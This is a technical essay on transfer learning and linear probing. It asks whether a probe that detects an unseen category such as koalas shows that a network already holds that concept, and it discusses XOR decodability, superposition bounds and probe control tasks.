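Yosinski and colleagues gave an influential early account of this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). In their account, the first layers of an image network learn features that suit almost any task, and later layers become more specific to the pretraining categories. They also found that transfer got worse as the pretraining and new tasks became less similar. More than a decade later, Tahir and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a precise theory of what makes two tasks similar.

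Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, try to identify exactly what kind of similarity matters, using a two-layer network simple enough to analyse. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of random weights and applies a nonlinear function to get the features, and the second turns the features into an answer. The network trains on pairs of classes with a squared-error loss, and the first layer takes only one training step. Each class is a cloud of points around its own average, with few extreme outliers. The analysis is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of examples, the length of the input and the number of features grow towards infinity in fixed proportion.

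Under these assumptions, Yoo and colleagues prove that the trained features are approximately the sum of two parts. The first is what the random weights would have produced anyway. The second, which they call the spike, contains everything important that training has added, and it depends on the input only through its dot product with certain directions. For two classes of equal size, there is one such direction:

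β = (average of class 1 − average of class 2) / 2

β points from one training class towards the other. If the classes were dogs and trucks, β would point from the average truck to the average dog, and training would affect the features of a koala photograph only to the extent that those features lay along that line.

Two measures then describe how an unseen class behaves. Cohesion is the average dot product between the features of two independent members of the same class. Separability is the same quantity for members of two different classes, with the sign reversed, so that it is high when their features point in opposite directions. Both turn out to be polynomials in β·µ, where µ is the average of the unseen class. Yoo and colleagues call β·µ the train-unseen similarity. If we keep only the linear term of the spike, the polynomials reduce to

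cohesion ≈ k(β·µ)²

separability ≈ −k(β·µ₁)(β·µ₂)

where k is a positive constant and µ₁ and µ₂ are the averages of two unseen classes.

In a made-up example, β·µ is 3 for koalas, 2 for wombats and −3 for forklifts. Koalas' cohesion and their separability from forklifts are both 9k. Their separability from wombats is −6k, because both animals fall on the dog side of the line and their features point the same way. Greater similarity to the training data would make the two animals even less separable. If β·µ doubled for both, each would become more cohesive, but their separability would fall to −24k.

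An unseen class therefore transfers well when it resembles the training classes and no other unseen class falls on the same side. It transfers badly when it is at right angles to β, because training then adds nothing and the network relies on its random weights. Training on more pairs of classes adds more directions, and one of them may separate koalas from wombats. But every direction in this model comes from the training classes, so a koala cluster can form without any learned direction that is specific to koalas. This is a reason to doubt premise 3.

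The model is very different from a real image network. Yoo and colleagues derive the full polynomials exactly, but they show that cohesion and separability rise and fall in this way only by computing values, and they leave a proof for later. Their measure of cohesion also grows when features simply become larger, so a high value does not guarantee that a cluster is tight for its size.

They therefore tested the prediction on photographs of cars, birds, household products and clothing, keeping some classes in each domain for testing. The score was the percentage of test photographs whose nearest neighbour in activation space belonged to the same class. A ResNet-18 trained only on cars scored 27 percent on new kinds of car, while one trained on birds scored 14 percent on the same cars. Training on the matching domain was best in 29 of 32 comparisons. In one exception, a ResNet-50 trained on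 birds scored 6.6 percent on new birds, while one trained on household products scored 9.8 percent. In a separate test, adding photographs from all of ImageNet to the training data gave no clear advantage over adding only the related categories.

The prediction about unseen classes on the same side also had some support. Removing these classes from the test raised the score by 2.3 percentage points more than removing the same number of classes at random, and it helped in about 83 percent of cases.

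*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses another simplified setting, in which a linear network trains on one task and then keeps its features fixed while a readout learns a second. The error on the second task depends on a related quantity, the dot product between the directions that solve the two tasks. Plentiful pretraining data consistently improved transfer in this setting.

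### Learning from two examples

The 2014 account suggests looking for reusable features some way below the output, before the layers become too specialized. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples in Computational Models* (Rule and Riesenhuber, 2021) tested whether the most specialized layer might be better when examples are scarce. The study is partly about how people can learn a new category from one or two examples. Its idea is that someone can learn what a platypus looks like by noticing that it resembles a duck, a beaver and a sea otter.

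They trained GoogLeNet, an image network, on 2.4 million photographs in 2,000 ImageNet categories. It chose the correct category 44.9 percent of the time. They then picked 100 other categories at random and trained readouts to recognize each one from activations at four places in the network. One set of activations, which they call the conceptual features, was the network's 2,000 category scores before the final step that turns them into probabilities. The other three sets, the generic features, came from an early layer, a middle layer and a layer just below the category scores.

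For each set of features, they trained 14,000 readouts, using 20 random draws of photographs for each of 100 categories at each of seven training-set sizes. The training sets ranged from one positive and one negative example to 64 of each. The negative examples were drawn at random from the other 99 categories.

They scored the readouts by d′, which measures how well a classifier separates two groups. It compares how often the classifier correctly labels koalas as koalas with how often it mislabels other animals as koalas, after converting both rates to z-scores. Random guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a classifier that labels 84 percent of koalas and 16 percent of other animals as koalas has a d′ of about 2.

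The conceptual features did better than the best generic ones at every training size from 2 to 32 positive examples. At 64, the difference had shrunk to 0.041 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Among the generic features, later layers did better than earlier ones. With only one positive and one negative example, performance was generally poor, which Rule and Riesenhuber attribute partly to the random choice of negative examples. For a koala readout, a wombat would be a more informative negative example than a teapot, because it looks more like a koala.

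The features that worked best were the ones that Rule and Riesenhuber call conceptual, but they were concepts of things other than the new category, so these results do not by themselves support premise 3. With this method, a new koala category would be a pattern of scores, perhaps high for bear and sloth, moderate for teddy bear and low for truck. The readout would build it from categories that the network already had, much as in the rival reading, except that the parts would include whole animals as well as ears and fur.

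The category scores also contain no information that the layer below them lacks. GoogLeNet computes each score as a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a linear readout of the layer can exactly reproduce any linear readout of the scores. The scores provide a shorter list of promising directions, which matters with only four training photographs but much less with 128. The number of examples a readout needs is therefore stronger evidence about how conveniently a layer arranges its information than about whether the layer contains a concept.

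Two features of the design make success easier than in a strict koala test. Most negative examples were nothing like the target, and a test category counted as new if it did not exactly duplicate a training category. For example, "car wheel" counted as new although the network had trained on bicycle wheels and steering wheels. Rule and Riesenhuber allowed this overlap deliberately because they were studying the use of such similarities. They also note that what GoogLeNet learns is purely visual and falls short of the concepts people use in everyday thought.

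### Labelled, unlabelled or absent

When someone says that a network never learned about koalas, they may have any of three situations in mind.

The network may already have been trained to classify koalas, even if the experimenter ignores that label. This is true of standard ImageNet networks, whose categories include koala (number 105 in a label file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face). Removing the output layer deletes the koala score, but training has adjusted all the layers below so that a weighted sum can pick out koalas. A new koala readout only has to recover something close to the weights the experimenter removed. In this case, Premise 1 is false and the readout's success is unsurprising.

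The pretraining data may instead contain koalas without labels. Some networks train on photographs alone, for example by predicting hidden parts of each picture, and a large collection from the web will include many koalas. A smaller number may appear in the backgrounds of photographs with other labels. The network has not been given a name for koalas, so premise 1 is true in one sense, but koala photographs have still helped to set its weights. Bau and colleagues found a similar case, an airplane detector in a network trained to recognize scenes. If a network developed a koala feature this way, that would be good evidence that a network can form a category without being given its name. It would not show that the network could represent an animal absent from its training data. Photographs with captions are a less clear case, because a caption such as "koala asleep in a tree" is in effect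 a label.

Koalas are a held-out category only if they are entirely absent from pretraining. Whatever the network computes for a koala photograph must then come from training on other things. The two-layer analysis meets this condition because the unseen classes have no influence on β. Sariyildiz and colleagues came close to meeting it with real photographs by strictly removing overlapping categories, though checking categories cannot rule out a stray animal in the background. Koalas could not be one of their new categories because their networks had trained on ImageNet's koala category.

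A koala readout could be 98 percent accurate in all three situations, but that accuracy would mean something different in each. An experimenter who downloads a pretrained network may not know which situation applies.

### Koala classifiers in practice

The published case that most resembles the koala experiment is a data-science company's demonstration, *Recognizing Animals in Photos* (Rogala, 2019). Rogala collected several hundred images each of koalas, kangaroos and Australian wilderness with neither animal, and set aside a fifth of them for checking. He started from a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Training only its last two layers gave an error of 1.98 percent, and training all its layers reduced this to 1.58 percent.

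The demonstration shows that transfer is quick and works well, which was its purpose. Koalas were already a labelled category in ImageNet, so it does not test whether a network can learn them as a new one. Kangaroos are closer to a new category because ImageNet has no label for them, but it does have "wallaby, brush kangaroo", and wallabies look much like kangaroos. The lower error came from fine-tuning, and even the higher one came from two trainable layers, which can combine features in ways that a single weighted sum cannot. The "other" images contained no wombats or teddy bears, so they were also easy to rule out.

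Ecologists have built koala detectors to count koalas from the air. In *Automated detection of koalas using low-level aerial surveillance and machine learning*, Corcoran, Denman and colleagues (2019) flew a drone with a thermal camera over eucalyptus forest in Queensland and combined two detectors to find the animals. One detector started from ImageNet weights and the other from weights trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose eighty object categories include bears and teddy bears but no koalas. The researchers fine-tuned both on 918 thermal images. In the test surveys, the system found 87 percent of the koalas that wore radio collars, while people who examined the same footage found 63 percent.

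*Automated Detection of Koalas with Deep Learning Ensembles* (2022) extended this work with sixty detectors, pretrained on MS-COCO and fine-tuned on 8,459 thermal images, 3,332 of which contained no koalas. Combinations of these detectors searched 27,330 images from a survey with 17 collared koalas. One combination found all 17, but it also tracked a very large number of other objects.

The COCO detectors are the closest real examples of koala detection without a koala category in pretraining, but they are poor evidence for premise 3. The pretraining images may include koalas even without a koala category, and developers often start COCO detectors from ImageNet weights, so the networks may have been trained on koala images before COCO. Fine-tuning on thousands of images then changed the networks further.

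In thermal images taken from sixty metres up, a koala is a small warm spot. When Corcoran and colleagues reviewed the detections, they accepted a spot as a possible koala if it was round, 3 to 30 pixels wide, in a tree canopy and almost still. Kangaroos were larger or faster, and in the open. Possums and large birds could look like koalas, and only the radio collars could confirm that a spot was a koala. A detector that relies on these cues can be very useful to ecologists without any information about a koala's ears, fur, nose or pouch.

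### What a clean experiment would remove

A well-controlled version of the koala experiment would start from random weights, because pretrained weights already reflect the data they were trained on. Researchers could then easily remove the koala category from ImageNet before training.

Finding the remaining koalas takes more work. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but a photograph may show several things. One labelled "sunglasses" may show a tourist holding a koala, and one labelled "toyshop" may show toy koalas on the shelves. An ordinary ImageNet network, trained with koalas, could flag likely cases in the other 999 categories for people to check. If the category is to be strictly held out, toys and drawings of koalas should be removed too, because a toy koala has the same combination of ears and nose as the animal.

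If the network also trains on captions, the ones about koalas need to be removed too. Deleting every caption with the word "koala" would miss those that use "native bear" or "kangaroo bear", which ImageNet lists as names for the animal, and those that describe it without naming it.

Whether to keep wombats and wallabies in the pretraining data is a separate decision. Keeping them tests whether the network can place a new marsupial among familiar ones, while removing them tests whether it can learn koalas using what it knows about bears, sloths and other mammals. An experimenter could run both versions.

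A second network should go through the same training with the koala photographs left in. If readouts on the two networks do equally well, koala photographs were not needed to make koalas decodable. If the second network does much better, the difference estimates how much direct training on koalas adds. The experimenter should choose the layer and all the training settings before looking at any koala results, because choices based on those results would reintroduce the information about koalas that was withheld from the first network.

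Using invented objects avoids most of the work of checking a pretraining set, because it can't contain photographs of them. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* describes experiments in which 70 people learned to tell apart pairs of computer-generated objects they had never seen before, and compares their progress with that of a large set of learning models. But an invented object isn't related to any real category, so an experiment with one could not test whether a network trained on wombats and wallabies treats a koala as another animal of the same kind.

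## Why a readout can find koalas without a koala feature

In the two-layer model of Yoo and colleagues, a koala cluster could form even though no learned direction was specific to koalas. That result depends on many assumptions, but a much simpler example raises the same problem for premise 3, the claim that such a small readout could succeed only if the network already had the concept.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a network trained without koalas has three features that are either on or off: tufted round ears (e), a large dark nose (n) and grey fur (f). Each is 1 if the photograph shows it and 0 if not. Suppose too that koalas are the only animals in the test with all three. An experimenter then trains a readout, which arrives at this rule:

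answer "koala" if e + n + f − 2.5 is above zero

The rule is right for all eight combinations of the three features. A koala, which has all three, scores 0.5. The three combinations with two features score −0.5, the three with one score −1.5, and a photograph with none scores −2.5. Multiplying the scores by ten moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, giving a p of 0.993 for the koala and at most 0.007 for anything else.

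The network supplied three numbers but did not compute "ears and nose and fur". That conjunction came from the −2.5, which the readout learned from the labels. So a readout can score perfectly on koalas even if the network has no koala feature, and premise 3 is false as stated.

The example also works if each feature is a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron. As long as none of the three directions is a linear combination of the other two, some list of weights w has a dot product of exactly 1 with each of them, so w·z gives the same total as before, ignoring whatever else is in the photograph.

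A linear readout's ability to detect exactly when an animal has both features depends on each feature being either on or off. Suppose instead that ears and noses come in degrees and count as present above 0.5. One animal scores 0.9 for ears and 0.3 for nose, and another scores 0.3 for ears and 0.9 for nose, so neither has both. A third animal, halfway between them, scores 0.6 on each and has both. But a linear readout's total for the third animal is always the average of its totals for the first two, so if it rejects both of them, it must also reject the third. With graded features, a readout can detect the conjunction only approximately, and the approximation improves as the features come closer to being on or off.

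### Exactly one of two

A linear readout cannot compute some combinations of features, even when each feature is perfectly on or off. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is on.

Ducks are a natural example. A male mallard has a green head and grey sides, and a female has a brown head and brown sides. A male shoveler has a green head and brown sides, and a male gadwall has a brownish head and grey sides. Suppose these are the only birds in the test, and the only features are "green head" (g) and "brown sides" (s). Then a bird is a mallard when it has exactly one of the two features.

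No linear readout of g and s can find the mallards. A readout with weights u and v and a constant b would have to satisfy four inequalities:

gadwall (g = 0, s = 0): b ≤ 0

male mallard (g = 1, s = 0): u + b > 0

female mallard (g = 0, s = 1): v + b > 0

shoveler (g = 1, s = 1): u + v + b ≤ 0

Adding the two mallard lines gives u + v + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives u + v + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist. More neurons would not help if the activation is only a sum of a green-head direction and a brown-sides direction, because any linear readout of that sum still reduces to one weight for g, one for s and a constant.

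There are sixteen ways to sort the four combinations of two features into yes and no, and a linear readout can compute fourteen of them. The exceptions are exclusive-or and its opposite, "both or neither".

A linear probe can read the exclusive-or if the network also has a neuron that is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Then g + s − 2(both) − 0.5 is above zero for mallards and below zero for the other two ducks. But a weighted sum of g and s can't compute "both". So when a linear probe succeeds on an exclusive-or, the network seems to have done some computation that the probe could not have done.

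A well-known experiment on the board game Othello fits this reasoning. Researchers trained a language model on Othello moves, then tried to read the positions of the black and white discs from its activations. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the first linear probes made many errors, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent. Later researchers probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that linear probes scored 99 percent on "mine" against "yours", compared with 62 to 75 percent on black against white. The errors of the first linear probes could therefore have led a sceptic to conclude wrongly that the model had no orderly representation of the board.

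Working out a disc's colour from whether it is mine or yours requires an exclusive-or with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Even if a network had a perfect direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is, the linear probe could not combine them to compute the colour, though the nonlinear probe could.

### The surprise of January 2024

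The Othello result suggests that a network does extra computation only when it is useful. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, however, had suggested that when a language model makes two features linearly decodable, it will often make their exclusive-or decodable too, even where the model has no obvious use for it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this was wildly implausible. In January 2024 he ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's suggestion.

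Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, and about 3,000 short statements about where cities are. Half were negated, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, so each statement had three yes-or-no features: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded the model's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80 percent of the statements and tested them on the rest.

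The probes could read from the activations whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". This combination, an exclusive-or, has no apparent use. Marks found probes for exclusive-ors with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he tried, including random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In one variation, he subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each one, and did the same for the other statements. No linear probe could then detect "not", but probes for the exclusive-or still worked.

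Training evidently mattered. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still find "Alice" and "not" but could not beat 75 percent on the exclusive-or. A probe can get 75 percent from the two separate features alone, because "at least one of Alice and not" agrees with "exactly one of Alice and not" in three of the four equally common cases. Another researcher, using a different model and Amazon reviews, got more than 90 percent on the separate features but at most 75 percent on the exclusive-or, though he called this a low-confidence result. The effect may not hold for every model and every pair of features.

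Marks had a good reason to expect probes to fail when conditions change. Suppose that every photograph in a koala training set was taken by day, and that the network has one direction for "koala" and an equally strong one for "exactly one of koala and night". The two always agree in daylight, so a probe trained on these photographs would put equal weight on both. At night they always disagree and cancel out, so the probe would do no better than guessing. If networks had such directions for every pair of features, probes would fail whenever conditions changed slightly. In practice they often still work fairly well, and Marks's own probe for truth, trained on Alice's statements, also worked on Bob's. A probe he trained on plain statements did much less well on negated ones.

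### Useful computation or by-product

The discussion that followed produced two kinds of explanation. One is that the model computes exclusive-ors because its task requires them. For example, whether a statement about a city's location is true is the exclusive-or of whether the city is in the country named and whether the sentence contains "not". A model might also compute many combinations in its early layers because those layers don't have the information to determine which ones the later layers will use. This is harder to believe for the exclusive-or of "true" and "banana".

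The other explanation is that exclusive-ors are a by-product. A model that computes two features with some of the same parts may compute the first slightly differently when the second is present. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a slight but systematic difference is enough for a probe to decode the exclusive-or. Marks leaned towards a related account, in which the probe adds up weak signals from many features that each happen to correlate a little with the combination, but he wasn't satisfied with it. Fabien Roger passed artificial data through small networks with random weights and found that exclusive-ors became decodable only when the input contained many copies of the same features.

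Under both explanations, the exclusive-or can be a weaker signal than the features it combines, and Marks's data fitted this. When he ranked the directions in activation space by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared in the first and "Alice" in the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onwards. If a probe relies mostly on the strong signals, the weak ones will do it little harm when conditions change.

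Later theoretical work helps explain this result. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that a network can compute "both" for a great many pairs of features with relatively few neurons, provided that only a few features are active at once. Using one neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Instead, each neuron can take input from a random group of features and respond when at least two of them are active. A readout then detects whether two particular features are both present by averaging all the neurons whose groups contain both. With m features, this takes on the order of m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and for m = 1,000 that power is 100. The exclusive-or of two features ("exactly one") is their sum minus twice "both", so a network that computes a few useful conjunctions this way could also make many useless exclusive-ors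 decodable. The proof applies to on-or-off features and very large networks, so it doesn't show that language models do this.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) takes up Marks's puzzle in a toy network for the same problem of computing "both" for every pair. Linear readouts could recover both a single feature and the exclusive-or of two features. The largest weight in the single-feature readout was 4, while the exclusive-or readout needed weights of up to about 13. People usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so a probe would tend to use the single feature when either one fits the labels. That would explain why probes still work under new conditions even though exclusive-ors can be decoded, but a toy network can't show that this happened in LLaMA.

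Marks's result matters for premise 3 because it weakens what seemed to be the one good kind of probing evidence for purposeful work. A decodable exclusive-or shows that something inside the network has combined the two features, but not that the network needed the combination, let alone that it has a concept of it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

We have assumed so far that features are directions and that activations are sums of them. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who stated it as the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the embedding of "king" from that of "queen" gives roughly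 the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman".

The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature that a network uses, and it is probably false. For example, researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some features. There is plenty of evidence for it, but according to the survey it is hard to refute, because success with one feature, in one layer of one model, doesn't guarantee success with another. The weak form also doesn't settle whether a koala's ears and nose are among the features that have directions.

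*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason to expect information in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to be linearly readable. Much of the information in a transformer passes from one part to the next through linear maps, which are tables of weights with no nonlinear step. Anything that such a map picks out must lie along the same directions in every context. This follows almost immediately from the paper's definitions, but Saurez, Lee and Har also ran an experiment. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which counting returns to 0 after 96, and replaced its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The answer to each division is the number that gives the dividend when multiplied by the divisor in this arithmetic. The nonlinear output layer reached about 95 percent accuracy, while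 a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In some training runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

This gives some support to the idea that the network represents ears and noses linearly, if later layers read them through linear maps to tell bears from dogs. It doesn't support the idea of a linear koala feature. A network trained without koalas has no koala output, so none of its layers has to read "koala" from the layer before.

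### Linear representation and linear accessibility

People often treat two claims about directions as the same. One is that the activation is a sum of feature directions, and the other is that a linear probe can recover each feature from the sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate them in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* They call the first linear representation:

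activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here z₁ is the strength of the first feature, a₁ is the direction in which the network writes it, and m is the number of features. The second claim is linear accessibility, which requires that each feature have a probe direction b_i that recovers its strength with an error below some small number ε:

|b_i · activation − z_i| < ε

The difference matters because networks seem to store many more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to one another, so a probe for round ears will pick up a little of every other feature in the photograph. These small errors can add up.

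Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons, d, a layer needs to store m features when at most k of them are active at once. If the decoder can be any procedure at all, older results give the answer that

d = O(k log(m/k))

neurons are enough. The O means "at most some constant times", for large values. If the decoder has to be linear, they prove that

d = O_ε(k² log m) is enough, and d = Ω_ε((k²/log k) log(m/k)) is necessary

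where Ω means "at least some constant times", and the constants depend on the permitted error ε. The total number of features comes in only through a logarithm, so either kind of decoder can cope with exponentially more features than neurons. The number active at once matters far more. Doubling it roughly doubles the neurons required in the first case and nearly quadruples them in the second.

The square comes from interference between features. With k features active, a probe can keep its total error below ε if each of them contributes less than ε/k. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a dot product of around 1/√d, so d must be on the order of (k/ε)². The proof also shows that no other arrangement of directions does much better. The same lower bound holds for on-or-off features when the probe only has to answer yes or no, even if the probe includes a constant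 and a sigmoid.

These bounds are for the worst case, in which the probes have to work for every possible set of k active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks what is enough for a given set of active features with high probability, if the directions are random. The answer is again proportional to k log m. With no noise, his formula is

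d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 10,000 features with ten active at once, an error below 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 1,160 neurons. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048. Real feature directions are not random, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an image network could have room for a great many decodable ears, noses and kinds of fur.

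A linear probe can fail to find koalas even if the network has a koala feature, because the network may represent the feature linearly but pack it too closely with others for a linear probe to read. Even when a probe succeeds, its weights need not point along any direction that the network uses to represent koalas. Garg and colleagues prove that the direction in which a network writes a feature and the direction that best reads it can be almost at right angles, although the two have to line up if all the directions have a length close to 1.

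In the opening example, suppose that ears, nose and fur each have a probe with an error below ε. Adding the three probe directions gives one readout that is within 3ε of e + n + f. Koalas are 0.5 above the threshold and the nearest other animals are 0.5 below it, so the readout is always right if ε is less than 1/6. Koalas are then perfectly decodable without being one of the m features in the sum. With more components, each probe has to be more accurate. Six components would require an error below 1/12.

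The same activation could be written with a single koala direction equal to a_e + a_n + a_f, so that a koala photograph contains one koala feature and no separate ears, nose or fur. The formula for linear representation allows either list of features, so one could object that the separate features were chosen to suit the argument. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes choosing between such lists by their length and by how many features they need to describe any one input. If the original features occur in every combination, any other list that is efficient on both counts will use at least twice as many features for some inputs. By this standard, ears, noses and fur are the basic features of a network trained on pandas, sloths and grey cats, because they occur separately in its training data, and a koala feature would be superfluous. If the three only ever occurred together,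 one feature would be enough to represent them all.

### What is left of premise 3

Whether a readout gets a category for nothing depends on the rule that connects the category to the network's components. With t for a long tail, and every feature on or off, some examples are:

| Rule | Linear readout that follows it |
|---|---|
| Ears, nose and fur | e + n + f − 2.5 |
| At least two of the three | e + n + f − 1.5 |
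| Any of the three | e + n + f − 0.5 |
| Ears and fur but no long tail | e + f − t − 1.5 |
| Exactly one of green head and brown sides | None |
| Ears and nose, or fur and tail | None |

A readout can't compute the last rule, for much the same reason that it can't compute the exclusive-or. An animal with only ears and nose belongs to the category, and so does one with only fur and tail. If the first animal's nose is swapped for the second's tail, one has ears and tail, the other has fur and nose, and neither belongs. Yet any weighted sum gives the new pair the same combined total as the old pair. A category whose members look quite different from the front and from behind could have this structure.

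A weaker version of premise 3 is true. If no weighted sum of a network's components picks out a category, but a linear readout of its activations does, then the network must already have combined some of the components. To apply this, an experimenter needs a reasonably complete list of the components. Mallards would be a poor test, because a real photograph also shows the shoveler's large bill, which a readout could use to identify mallards without computing the exclusive-or.

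Koalas are a poor test of whether a network has a concept, because they are especially easy to identify from a combination of parts. Males and females look much alike, and few other animals share the combination of ears, nose and fur, so a rule such as "has most of these features" would probably find nearly all koalas.

The readout's scores for other animals might be more informative than its accuracy. In the three-feature example, an animal with two koala-like features scores higher than an animal with one, and a truck scores lowest. If the readout relied on an on-or-off koala feature, the animal with two koala-like features and the truck would get the same score. An experimenter could collect photographs of grey cats, round-eared bears and dark-nosed dogs, and check whether scores rise with the number of koala-like features. If they do, that would suggest the readout is combining separate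 features. If everything except koalas gets the same low score, that would be some evidence of a koala feature, though only an intervention could show whether the network used it.

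## What probe accuracy measures and the controls it needs

A koala probe's accuracy depends on the network's activations, the probe's training and the choice of photographs. According to Premise 3, the accuracy comes almost entirely from the network. Before accepting that, an experimenter has to measure how accurate the probe would be with a worse network, meaningless labels or photographs without koalas.

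### Fitting any labels at all

Suppose the experimenter has 200 photographs and a layer with 768 numbers, a common width for vision transformers. The probe fits the labels if it has weights w and a constant b such that w·z + b equals 1 for every koala and −1 for every other photograph. This gives 200 equations with 769 unknowns, which have a solution however the photographs are labeled, as long as no photograph's activation is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. Real photographs almost always meet this condition.

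The probe can fit any of the 2^200 possible ways to label the photographs, so it would get all 200 right even if the experimenter chose the labels by tossing a coin.

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a linear classifier can fit for any number of points in general position. With N photographs, d dimensions and a constant b, the count is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

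where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. As long as N is at most d + 1, this equals 2^N, which is every possible labelling. With 768 dimensions, the probe can fit all labellings of up to 769 photographs, exactly half the labellings of 1,538 and almost none of the labellings of 2,000.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on 100 photographs each. There were far more activation values than photographs, and every probe fitted its training set perfectly.

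A probe trained on labels chosen by coin toss would do no better than guessing on new photographs, so only accuracy on new photographs counts. That accuracy is uncertain when the test is small. A score of 90 percent on 100 new photographs has a margin of error of about six points, which matters when comparing two probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses bounds from learning theory to estimate how many training examples such comparisons need.

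### Raw pixels and untrained networks

The simplest control is to train the same kind of probe on the pixels of the same photographs instead of the network's activations, and test it on the same new photographs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this probe has many inputs, but no layers have processed them. If it can still identify koalas, they were easy to distinguish before the network processed the photographs, perhaps because most koala photographs are grey in the middle and green around the edges.

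de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, measured how well a linear model could predict the attributes in their datasets from the raw images. For ImageNet attributes such as "furry" and "striped", it was right 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For attributes of German traffic signs, it was right 84 percent of the time. A probe that scores 90 percent on traffic signs is therefore much weaker evidence about its network than one that scores 90 percent on furriness.

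The next control is to fit a probe at the same layer of a second network that has the same architecture but is untrained, with its weights left at their random starting values. Repeating this with several random starts shows how much the result varies. This control tests whether the probe succeeds only because the layer is large. That is a real danger, because in a simulation by Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, probes on a trained and an untrained network did equally well.

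Language researchers ran into the same problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. A linear probe for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer. It scored 96.3 percent on a version that kept the trained layer for individual words but had random weights in the layers that combine words in context. Most words have a usual part of speech, and the random layers evidently left enough information about each word for the probe to match it to that part of speech. The similar scores therefore don't show that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

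Suppose a koala probe scores 97 percent on the pretrained network and 70 percent on the untrained one. Training on other animals and objects then accounts for the 27-point difference. That difference could come from better features for ears, noses and fur, so this control cannot show that training produced a koala feature.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by memorization. For each real task, they made a control task with random labels. In the real task, the probe assigns one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the same 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these assignments, so the probe has to memorize them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

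selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe matched the linear one on the real task, but it could have learned almost any list of labels. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer a comparison to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

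Selectivity also separates ELMo's second layer from the untrained version. Their accuracies were almost the same, but the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one.

To adapt this control to koalas, an experimenter needs groups that recur across photographs, as words recur across sentences. Shuffling the labels among individual photographs would not work as a control, because no photograph appears twice. Nothing the probe memorized would help it with new photographs, so it would score about 50 percent however powerful it was. Shuffling is still a worthwhile check for mistakes, since a higher score would suggest that some photographs are in both the training set and the test set.

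A control that assigns labels by species would work. The experimenter could take a hundred kinds of animal that were all absent from pretraining, label each kind "yes" or "no" at random, and test the probe on new photographs of the same kinds. If each kind forms a tight cluster in the activations, Cover's result also applies to the clusters, so a linear probe in 768 dimensions can fit any of the 2^100 possible labellings. The probe might learn to separate wombats, herons and trout from everything else, even though nobody would say that the network already had a concept of that group. A high score on this control would show that a linear probe can build categories the network never had, which is the rival reading of the koala experiment.

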